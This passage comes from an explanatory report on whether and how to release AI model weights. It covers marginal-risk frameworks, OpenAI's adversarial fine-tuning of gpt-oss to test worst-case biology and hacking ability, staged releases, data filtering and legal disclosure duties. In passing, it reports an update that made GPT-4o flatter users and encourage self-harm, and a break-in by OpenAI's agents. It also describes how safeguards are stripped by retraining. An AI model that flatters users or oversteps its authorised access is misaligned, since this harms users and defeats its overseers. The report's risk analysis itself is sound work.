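| Evaluation code | Writing the software that lets a model use tools, and finding a way to measure whether a modified model has improved | A capable model, and any hazardous test items that the evaluators withheld |
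| Training code | Engineering work and some failed experiments | Data, computing power and people who can manage a large training run |
| Training data | Collecting and cleaning text | Computing power and expertise |
| Weights | Nearly the whole cost of building the model | Hardware to run it, and whatever the crime itself requires, such as materials, practical skill and time |

The table describes large models, since these distinctions nearly disappear for small ones like the heart-attack formula.

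Computing power is the main obstacle to training a language model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would cost around $6 million at the prices of the time. The leading models now cost hundreds of millions. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million chip-hours to train but runs on a single high-end chip. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

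Test items can be more useful to an attacker than the code around them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a more dangerous version of gpt-oss, partly on public biology questions and hacking exercises. This risk is separate from contamination, and it is a reason to withhold hazardous items even from people who would never build a rival model.

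### Why weights are different

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts on its own servers. After outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If someone had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

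Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But people who already have copies can still use them and pass them on.

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do with it. A company that hosts its model can check customers' identities, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards.

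Hosted models aren't safe by default either. Their safeguards also fail, and thieves could steal their weights, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025. But a company can still act after it discovers a problem with a hosted model, while preventing misuse of an open-weight model depends almost entirely on what the developer finds before release.

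### Marginal risk, step by step

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors developed a framework for assessing it because people were drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, an open-weight model can give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but the internet can too.

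The framework has six steps, borrowed from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. Applied to the biological risks of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, they look like this:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the attackers, their resources and their method. OpenAI's threshold for concern in biology was a model that would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. For the person modifying the model, it assumed someone with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't build such a model from scratch. These may be different people, because an expert can share a modified copy with novices.
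2. **Estimate the existing risk.** OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This shows what other models could do, but not how likely an attack was to begin with.
3. **List the existing defences.** Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, for instance. OpenAI's study didn't assess how well such defences work.
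4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Most of OpenAI's work went into this step.
5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** OpenAI calls for broader investment in resilience to biological threats but doesn't estimate what it could achieve. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI-related risks.
6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** OpenAI admits that its training sets were small, its tools were simple and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

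OpenAI's study therefore covers the model's capabilities in detail but gives little information about the conditions into which it was released. Such gaps are common. Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but can't establish an increase in risk by itself.

They also assessed two cases themselves. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, since open models had already caused demonstrated harm and the tools could run on a phone. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools.

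The second judgement needs redoing. It dates from early 2024, long before OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for hacking, and it assumed that defenders would keep having better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Kapoor and colleagues listed these assumptions under step 6, so readers can see which parts of the argument to recheck.

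The framework alone isn't enough for a developer to decide whether to release a model, because it includes no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits. It also can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested open-weight models as released, for example by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. A determined attacker will modify the model, so OpenAI made modified versions of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. One rarely refused anything. The company trained others further, using its best internal methods, to make them as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not publish these versions.

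In biology, the results depended heavily on the kind of question.

| Test | How people did | How the biology version did |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Experts scored about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert (80th percentile); 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
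| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | A median of 42%; 54% for the experts' consensus | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures that experts had used themselves | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below this |

The model was good at written knowledge but worse at diagnosing laboratory problems, where a novice would presumably need the most help.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's strongest hosted model in the study, on the multiple-choice test and lower on the others. According to the model card, however, o3 did best on every one of these tests for which the card names a leader, including the multiple-choice one. The results probably differ because, according to a footnote in the paper, the researchers tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card used the released one. A one-point difference is well within chance, but the two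 documents came out in the same month and name different winners on the multiple-choice test.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that designed the virology test discussed earlier, also ran four tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

For hacking, the extra training barely helped. The modified model scored three points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each exercise to solve three-quarters of them. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy tool use, which training on hacking exercises didn't fix.

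OpenAI concluded that even the modified versions stayed below its "High" threshold in both areas, and that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available. This is the most thorough published test of its kind among the studies discussed here, but it overstates the risk in some ways and understates it in others.

- The rival open-weight models got no extra training and, in OpenAI's own biology tests, no web browsing. With the same treatment they would probably have scored higher, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was.
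- OpenAI may have failed to reach the model's upper limit. A better-equipped attacker could use specialised software, larger training sets or more elaborate ways of dividing up the work.

The first error doesn't affect the claim that gpt-oss was below the "High" threshold, but the second does.

Three outside reviewers, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, saw an early draft of the study and unpublished details, and questioned the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. One urgent recommendation it did not adopt was to use a stronger elicitation method, which selects the best of several attempts, on all the tests. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this and expected little further gain. Most model reports don't let readers see this kind of disagreement.

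### Can risk rise in small steps?

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the comparison, two Chinese companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI then added. The new models were good enough that gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance, so its estimated marginal risk fell even though it was no less capable than before.

This is the main criticism of marginal risk. If each developer compares its model with the latest one available, a long series of releases can pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. With a starting risk *R*<sub>0</sub> and an increase Δ from each release, the total after *n* releases is

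$$R_n = R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 1%, and every developer agrees not to release a model that would add more than 0.2 percentage points. Twenty releases that each add 0.1 points would all be acceptable, but together they would raise the chance to 3%.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues that developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. A company can withdraw a hosted model if the total risk becomes too high, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

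Rival companies make the problem worse because they don't share a baseline for measuring added risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models, its competitors' models, or the models it expects competitors to release soon. Under the last option, every company could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others are about to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists inconsistent baselines as an unsolved problem.

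Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer's decision changes. If people can already download an equally capable model, a developer that keeps its own weights secret protects nobody from that model. A rule based only on total risk would still forbid the release, and the public would lose the benefits without becoming safer. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accordingly prefers marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is measured in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

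Both arguments can be right, since one is about a single decision and the other is about the combined effect of many. The obvious remedy is to use two tests, as the *International AI Safety Report* recommends when it says companies or regulators should first set a tolerable level of risk. A developer would then release a model only if its marginal risk is small and the total risk stays below that level. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss, since its "High" threshold doesn't move when competitors release new models. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of small steps could eventually reach dangerous levels.

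This remedy requires measuring total risk in percentages, which nobody can do. Companies instead use thresholds for what a model can do, which are easier to test but only loosely related to the chance of an attack. A threshold also doesn't settle what to do once another developer's open-weight model has crossed it. By then the useful options are mostly defensive, such as better DNA screening and faster repair of software flaws, which reduce the harm that any model can do.

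### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to match a closed model is roughly how long the closed model's safeguards delay access to its abilities. Defenders can use that time to prepare.

Estimates of the gap range from about 4 months to about a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, though their chart's caption gives approximately one year. Casper and colleagues cite 6 to 12 months. Later in 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put it at about 4 months overall, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. The later estimates are lower, but they use different tests, so they don't prove that the gap has halved.

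OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking in September 2026. If the UK institute's figure for the lag applied to Astra, someone could publish the weights of a model with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. This projection is rough, because developers who could build such a model might decide not to publish its weights, and a lag measured on one set of tasks may not hold for the abilities behind Astra's rating.

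The developer of the strongest open-weight model adds the most risk, because there is no equivalent to download. A developer that releases a similar model a month later adds much less, even if its model is slightly better in some respects. If releases were judged only by the risk they add, companies would therefore have a reason to let someone else go first.

Only a study with human participants can measure how much a model helps people, and benchmark gaps can't show it. In the one randomised trial that has tested this in a biology laboratory, published in 2026, novices with access to AI models were not significantly more likely to complete a series of tasks than novices with only the internet. This null result doesn't prove safety, but it is mildly reassuring about gpt-oss, which came from the same period as the trial's models, mid-2025. It is much less reassuring about today's models. If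 open-weight models trail closed ones by a year at most, the best ones anyone can now download are probably stronger than anything the novices had.

Tests of this kind are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out, as the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canadian legislators (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker in advance under six headings: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A result such as "little help to novices" would then come with a definition of "novice", and two developers could check whether they had tested for the same kind of attacker.

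### What open weights make possible

The benefits of open weights are easier to observe than the risks, although few studies have measured them either.

A researcher who keeps a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment years later. With a hosted model, the researcher depends on the company to keep it available. Kapoor and colleagues complain that developers regularly retire hosted models, which undermines reproducibility.

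A hospital team might test a hosted model on 500 doctors' letters, find that it identifies the right diagnosis in 88% of them, and publish the result. If the company replaced the model with a newer one a year later and shut down the old version, a second team running the same letters and code on the replacement might get 81%.

A gap of seven points with so many letters is unlikely to be due to chance. The new model may be worse at this task, or the first team may have made a mistake, such as counting some wrong answers as right. To find out, the second team would have to run the old model again, which it can't do. Nobody can now confirm or refute the published 88% unless the first team kept its logs, and even those would only let others check the scoring.

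If the first team had used an open-weight model, the second could run the same weights with the same settings, though it would still need the full record of the original test. A score near 88% would support the first team's result and show that the newer model is worse at reading these letters, while a score near 81% would point to an error in the original study.

Another benefit of releasing weights is independent safety testing. Some research requires access to a model's internal calculations, which a company's paid interface doesn't provide. Donnelly and colleagues could run the experiment on hidden test recognition described earlier because they were able to retrain an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder legitimate studies. Kapoor and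 colleagues give the example of researchers who simulate how people behave online, including their abusive comments, which most closed models would refuse to write.

For a hospital or a bank, privacy may be the most important advantage of open weights, because confidential records can stay on its own computers. OpenAI made a related case for gpt-oss in global health, where privacy and cost can both be obstacles. gpt-oss-120b scored close to o3 on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations.

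Open weights also let smaller companies build products without training their own model or depending on one supplier. Communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can run models on their own systems to look for flaws. The effect on competition is limited because everyone still needs chips from a concentrated market.

Some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and most open-weight developers don't publish that data. Public access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine the model.

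### Who holds which position?

The sources discussed here differ mainly on how dangerous a model has to be before its developer should withhold the weights, and on who has to prove it. None of them argues that all weights should be public or that all should be secret.

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that, in most areas, research hadn't yet shown how much risk open models add, and called for better studies. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Their worked example on fake sexual images suggests that these ties didn't stop them from finding a serious risk.

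The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, but Bengio and colleagues don't treat missing evidence as a reason to go ahead with a release. They write that developers should evaluate the risks before any open-weight release, and that the evaluation should account for people modifying the model. The report's agreement with the other research is less independent than it seems, because Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper were on the team that wrote it.

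OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss after testing a worst case, but it withholds those of GPT-6 Cyber and limits access to approved customers. When it released gpt-oss, its researchers expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" threshold if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical questions about releasing open-weight models safely. Some concern what developers can do before full release, such as excluding hazardous training data or releasing a model in stages.

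Z.AI, a Chinese developer whose business depends on open weights, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the social enterprise Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in it that the same ability is more likely to cause harm in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because the developer has no control after release. They conclude that developers of open-weight models should act on warning signs earlier, but only for models near the frontier, so that ordinary releases don't face the same burden.

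The framework is less careful, however, about the benefits of openness. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the claim that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. The report makes that claim only about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", a condition that Tse and colleagues leave out. Their framework covers frontier models, whose developers have to establish before release whether this condition holds.

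## What lies between full release and full withholding?

A developer worried about misuse has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table lists seven, roughly from least to most open. The order is rough because developers can combine some of them, for example by releasing filtered weights in stages.

| Option | What others can check | What misuse it hinders | How it fails |
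|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | Whether the method makes sense and fits the claims | Any direct use of the model | Other teams rebuild the model from the description |
| Code without weights | How the developer trained and tested the model | Use by anyone who can't afford the training | A well-funded team trains its own copy |
| Hosted access | How the model responds to new test items | Removal of safeguards; unobserved abuse | Users get around the safeguards, or thieves take the weights |
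| Managed access to weights | Approved researchers can examine and retrain the model | Casual misuse | Vetting is weak, or one approved user leaks a copy |
| Staged release | More at each stage | Misuse during the delay | Nobody uses the delay, or a rival releases an equivalent |
| Weights trained without hazardous data | Nearly everything, except abilities the model never learned | Misuse that depends on the missing knowledge | Someone adds the knowledge back |
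| Full release | Everything, including the training if the data are public | Only what a licence deters | Nobody can enforce the licence or recall the weights |

### AlphaFold 3: a description and a website

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, but this paper came with pseudocode, a step-by-step description that a computer can't run. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept most drug-like molecules.

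More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and said he had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Limited to ten predictions a day, a scientist could check a few of the model's results but couldn't test it on thousands of molecules, or on the new drug candidates for which accuracy matters most.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, and that biosecurity is one factor it considers. DeepMind also had a commercial reason for secrecy, because Isomorphic Labs uses the model to look for new drugs. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered.

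Days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months. On 11 November 2024 it published the code and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only. By then others were already rebuilding the model. Chai Discovery, a start-up, had released a similar model in September, and later in November a group at MIT released Boltz-1, with code and weights that anyone could use for any purpose. A description detailed enough to convince reviewers probably also lets a capable rival rebuild the model, so withholding the code and weights delayed open equivalents by about six months.

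### What hosted access can and can't control

The main advantage of hosting a model is that the developer can withdraw it. *OpenAI to release new frontier AI model* (Nair, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable and Mythos models, then lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. A company can also release a hosted model in stages, as OpenAI did when it opened GPT-5.6 first to a small group of vetted partners and then to the public.

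Hosting doesn't stop all misuse. Anthropic has warned that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Hosted models can also reveal data that the developer meant to keep private. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) considers an attacker who can only send a model the start of a DNA sequence and read the model's continuation. The researchers ran 304 such tests on a model called Evo 2. Its training data are public, but a successful attack on a hospital-hosted model trained on patients' DNA could expose private data.

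Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that leading American models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so the company used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2.

### Managed access, and the effect of one leak

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

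The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose each approved user independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

which is about 5% for 50 users and 63% for 1,000. Managed access therefore suits a model that a few dozen laboratories need. If thousands of people need it, a hosted service is easier to defend.

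Developers could also give users less than a complete copy of a model. Casper and colleagues describe "split" deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the two computers must communicate throughout each answer. If the part on the server is small, attackers can also easily reconstruct it. Another approach ties a model to particular secure hardware. A third encrypts the model so that it runs without revealing its weights, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of weights, while the leading language models have hundreds of billions or more.

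### Staged release: GPT-2

The best-known staged release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released only a version with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out on 5 November.

OpenAI used the nine months fairly well. It shared the larger versions with outside research groups, which studied how convincing the text was, how to detect it and how extremists might adapt the model. OpenAI's own assessment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), reported that people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. A detection program identified the full model's text about 95% of the time,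 which OpenAI considered too low to rely on without other evidence.

The assessment found no strong evidence of misuse so far. That result is hard to interpret because the delay may have prevented some harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also couldn't see everything people did with the versions it had released.

In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the full-size GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding weights therefore protects a model only while it is expensive for others to replicate.

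### Staged release: GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

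*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that the delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Two weeks is also a short time for defenders. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Some repairs may already have been under way, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, could hardly fix that many in two weeks.

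A bigger problem is that much of what Z.ai was delaying was already public. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been available since June, and all the improvement came from post-training. On ExploitGym, with a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 869 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 130. A well-resourced group could have started from GLM-5.2 and tried to reproduce that improvement.

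### Evo 2: leaving hazardous data out

Evo 2 is a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a research nonprofit, released with its partners in February 2025. The developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life, and it can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. They published the weights, code and training data, but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, from the data used to train the model. In their own tests, the model did poorly on those viruses, as they had intended.

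Other researchers sometimes describe this exclusion incorrectly. The training data include viruses that infect bacteria, which is why the study of training-data extraction could test for them, but *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) states that the data contain no viral genomes at all. A developer who relies on exclusion should publish its exact scope, since readers may otherwise assume it covers more than it does.

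Exclusion has an advantage over safeguards added later, because an attacker can't restore knowledge the model never had. But someone with the weights can try to add that knowledge through further training. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. Its predictions improved even for viruses it hadn't seen, although on one important task it scored only 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The further training had partly undone the exclusion, but the model was still far from being able to design a working virus.

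Filtering training data has also had mixed results in language models. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a whole scientific field can make a model resist thousands of steps of further training. Safeguards added after training have lasted several hundred steps at most when other researchers attacked them. But filtering seems to work poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

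Even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so finding suitable data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper.

Filtering in that study took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. It is probably most effective against people who cannot retrain a model or get a retrained copy.

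### What full release allows, and why licences do little

Outsiders who have a model's weights can test it without asking its developer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. This was a useful independent check, but it came too late to influence the release.

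Public weights can also settle simple factual disputes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, while the model's download page lists 753 billion. Anyone with the files can count the parameters, which nobody outside the company could do for a closed model.

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Others don't restrict use, as with GLM-5.3, which has the standard MIT software licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Restrictions also tend to disappear when people modify a model and upload the new version. A restrictive licence may still deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it won't stop someone already planning a crime.

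### Who decides whether authors may withhold code or weights?

Journals and conferences usually ask authors to disclose what they are withholding, but say much less about how strong a safety reason must be.

Under *Nature*'s policy, authors must declare restrictions on code when they submit a paper, and editors can reject it if important code is unavailable. Editors may consult biosecurity specialists but make the final decision. Authors are also expected to show custom code to reviewers who ask for it. Dunbrack's experience suggests that editors can waive this expectation, even though showing code to a reviewer bound by confidentiality is much less risky than publishing it.

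In its 2025 checklist, the machine learning conference NeurIPS asks authors who release a high-risk model or dataset to describe their safeguards, such as usage rules, restricted access or filters. Authors who don't release code must still offer a reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results, such as access for registered users. Specialist ethics reviewers can advise on difficult papers, and the programme chairs decide whether to accept them.

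In both cases, the authors decide first and know the most about the danger. An editor can refuse to publish the paper but has no routine way to check whether the claimed danger is real.

In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft examined whether AI-redesigned toxins could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. They helped improve that software before publication, and gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews requests and grants different levels of access. Critics who want to check the study therefore don't need the researchers' permission. The arrangement depends on IBBIS having enough money and expertise to keep judging requests for years.

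A paper that withholds something should explain how its authors reached that decision. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers document the controls they considered and the reasons for their choice. Journals could adopt this recommendation for papers about risky models without having to decide which risks justify secrecy.

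### Procedures proposed for open-weight releases

In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A "green" model, whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after hostile modification, can be released in full. A "yellow" model needs a restricted or staged release. The developer of a "red" model suspends the release and reassesses it.

To choose a zone, developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a capable attacker could make it do, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under the framework, developers should also retest the model after any material change, such as a change to its post-training or its ability to use tools. This would apply to GLM-5.3, whose gains all came from post-training.

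Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the four factors together, without a separate test for each. This is realistic, since nobody can measure society's resilience on the same scale as a model's abilities. But two developers could then put the same model in different zones, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong.

The attacker profiles that Zhang proposed in June 2026 would make part of this judgement more precise. Before testing, developers would choose a level for each of six attacker attributes, such as money and prior knowledge. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers write before a trial. The profiles would improve the evidence for a release decision, but the proposal deliberately leaves open how much risk is acceptable and when to stage a release.

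Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access in which a model becomes more open only if there is credible evidence that its developers can control the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the proposal is hard to apply without a standard for how much evidence is enough, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly accepted one. As a result, one company can publish a type of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

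The next table compares three of the proposed steps, and the reporting of results, with what developers published. The 2025 figures come from Casper and colleagues, who read the documents for ten of the year's most downloaded open-weight model families. GLM-5.3 is a particularly good test for 2026 because Z.ai helped write the framework, which presents this release as an example of good practice.

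| Proposed step | Ten model families, 2025 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hazardous training data | Six mention choosing data for safety, some in one to three sentences | Nothing in the model card |
| Test the model after hostile modification | One, gpt-oss | No results in the model card |
| Release in stages | None | Two weeks with vetted partners |
| Publish evaluation results | Not part of the comparison | Detailed hacking scores, but no results from the safety evaluation that delayed the weights |

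Casper and colleagues caution that developers may take steps they don't report, and Z.ai may have done so too. Z.ai also published the framework three months after GLM-5.3 came out. Still, under the framework, testing after hostile modification is a necessary step for open-weight releases, and readers of the model card can't tell whether Z.ai took it.

The card's reporting is much better for ordinary benchmarks. For CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, it gives the harness, temperature, answer limit, number of tasks and steps taken to prevent cheating. These details let readers check the claim that GLM-5.3 beat its American rivals. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8%. With 1,507 tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

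On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 130 times, fewer than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's 293. The card gives a good picture of what the model could do in the developer's tests, but it includes little about how the developer decided that releasing it was safe.

### A worked decision: a model that designs proteins

Suppose a university group has trained a model that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. The group wants to use it for cheap diagnostic tests, but a biosecurity adviser worries that someone could use it to redesign a harmful protein. The group has two versions, one trained on all the available data and one without hazardous protein families.

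**The risk test.** Before testing, the group describes the attacker it has in mind as three people with graduate training in biology, $50,000 for computing and one year. The adviser chooses a harmless design task that needs similar skills. The group then sets two limits:

- After retraining, the new model must not beat the best public tool by 5 percentage points or more, even at the upper end of the margin of error. The public tool gets the same retraining.
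- No version may succeed more than 30% of the time, however good the public tools become.

The first limit is on marginal risk and the second is on total risk. An outside team retrains each model within the attacker's budget, and a laboratory tests 1,000 designs from each version.

| Model | Success rate as trained | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Best public tool | 12% | 15% |
| New model, all data | 22% | 24% |
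| New model, hazardous data left out | 13% | 19% |

As trained, the filtered version is only 1 point better than the public tool, with a margin of about 3 points, so it would pass. After retraining, the difference is

$$4 \pm 196\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times0.81}{1000}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{1000}} \approx 4 \pm 3.3 \text{ points}$$

The true difference could be as high as 7.3 points, so the filtered version fails the first limit. The unfiltered version fails by more, with a difference of 9 points. Both stay below the 30% ceiling.

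The group decides not to publish the weights of either version for now. Publishing only a description would repeat the problem with AlphaFold 3, since reviewers couldn't test the model and other teams might rebuild it anyway. The group therefore offers the filtered version through a website that screens requests, and an outside body gives that version's weights to approved laboratories. The unfiltered version stays private, and the paper makes no claims about its usefulness.

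The group publishes the training code because training the model cost $400,000, eight times the imagined attacker's budget. If training had cost $20,000, the attacker could have afforded it, and publishing the code would have been almost the same as publishing the weights.

The group will repeat the risk test after a year, or sooner if a better public tool appears. If the filtered version then passes both limits, the group will release its weights. Unlike a fixed two-week delay, the withholding will continue until the risk that justified it is gone.

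**What goes into the paper.** The paper contains:

- the method, the training and evaluation code, and the laboratory results for every harmless design;
- the weights of a small demonstration model, trained on a few harmless protein families, so that readers can run the code;
- the attacker profile, both limits, the success rates and the name of the team that did the retraining;
- a list of what the group withheld and why, who decides on access and when the group will review the decision.

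The public version describes the adviser's test task only in general terms and includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full description.

A reviewer can still try new targets on the website, using an anonymous account arranged by the editor so that the authors don't know who is asking. The reviewer can also run the code on the demonstration model, recalculate the success rates and margins, and check whether the group applied the limits it had set.

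An ordinary reviewer can't judge whether the harmless task resembles the dangerous one, so the editor asks a second biosecurity specialist, who had no part in the project, to read the full description, compare it with the fingerprint and sign a statement of what they found. If the specialist thinks the task was too easy or irrelevant, the editor can hold the paper until the group repeats the test. The group still controls the weights at that point, so a bad result could change who gets them.

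## What does the law require developers to disclose?

Most of the disclosures described so far are voluntary, but large AI developers now have legal duties. The European Union requires them to give a regulator a detailed account of their tests, most of which is not made public. California requires them to publish summaries, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

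### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, their developers must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to regulators who ask for it;
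- give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do;
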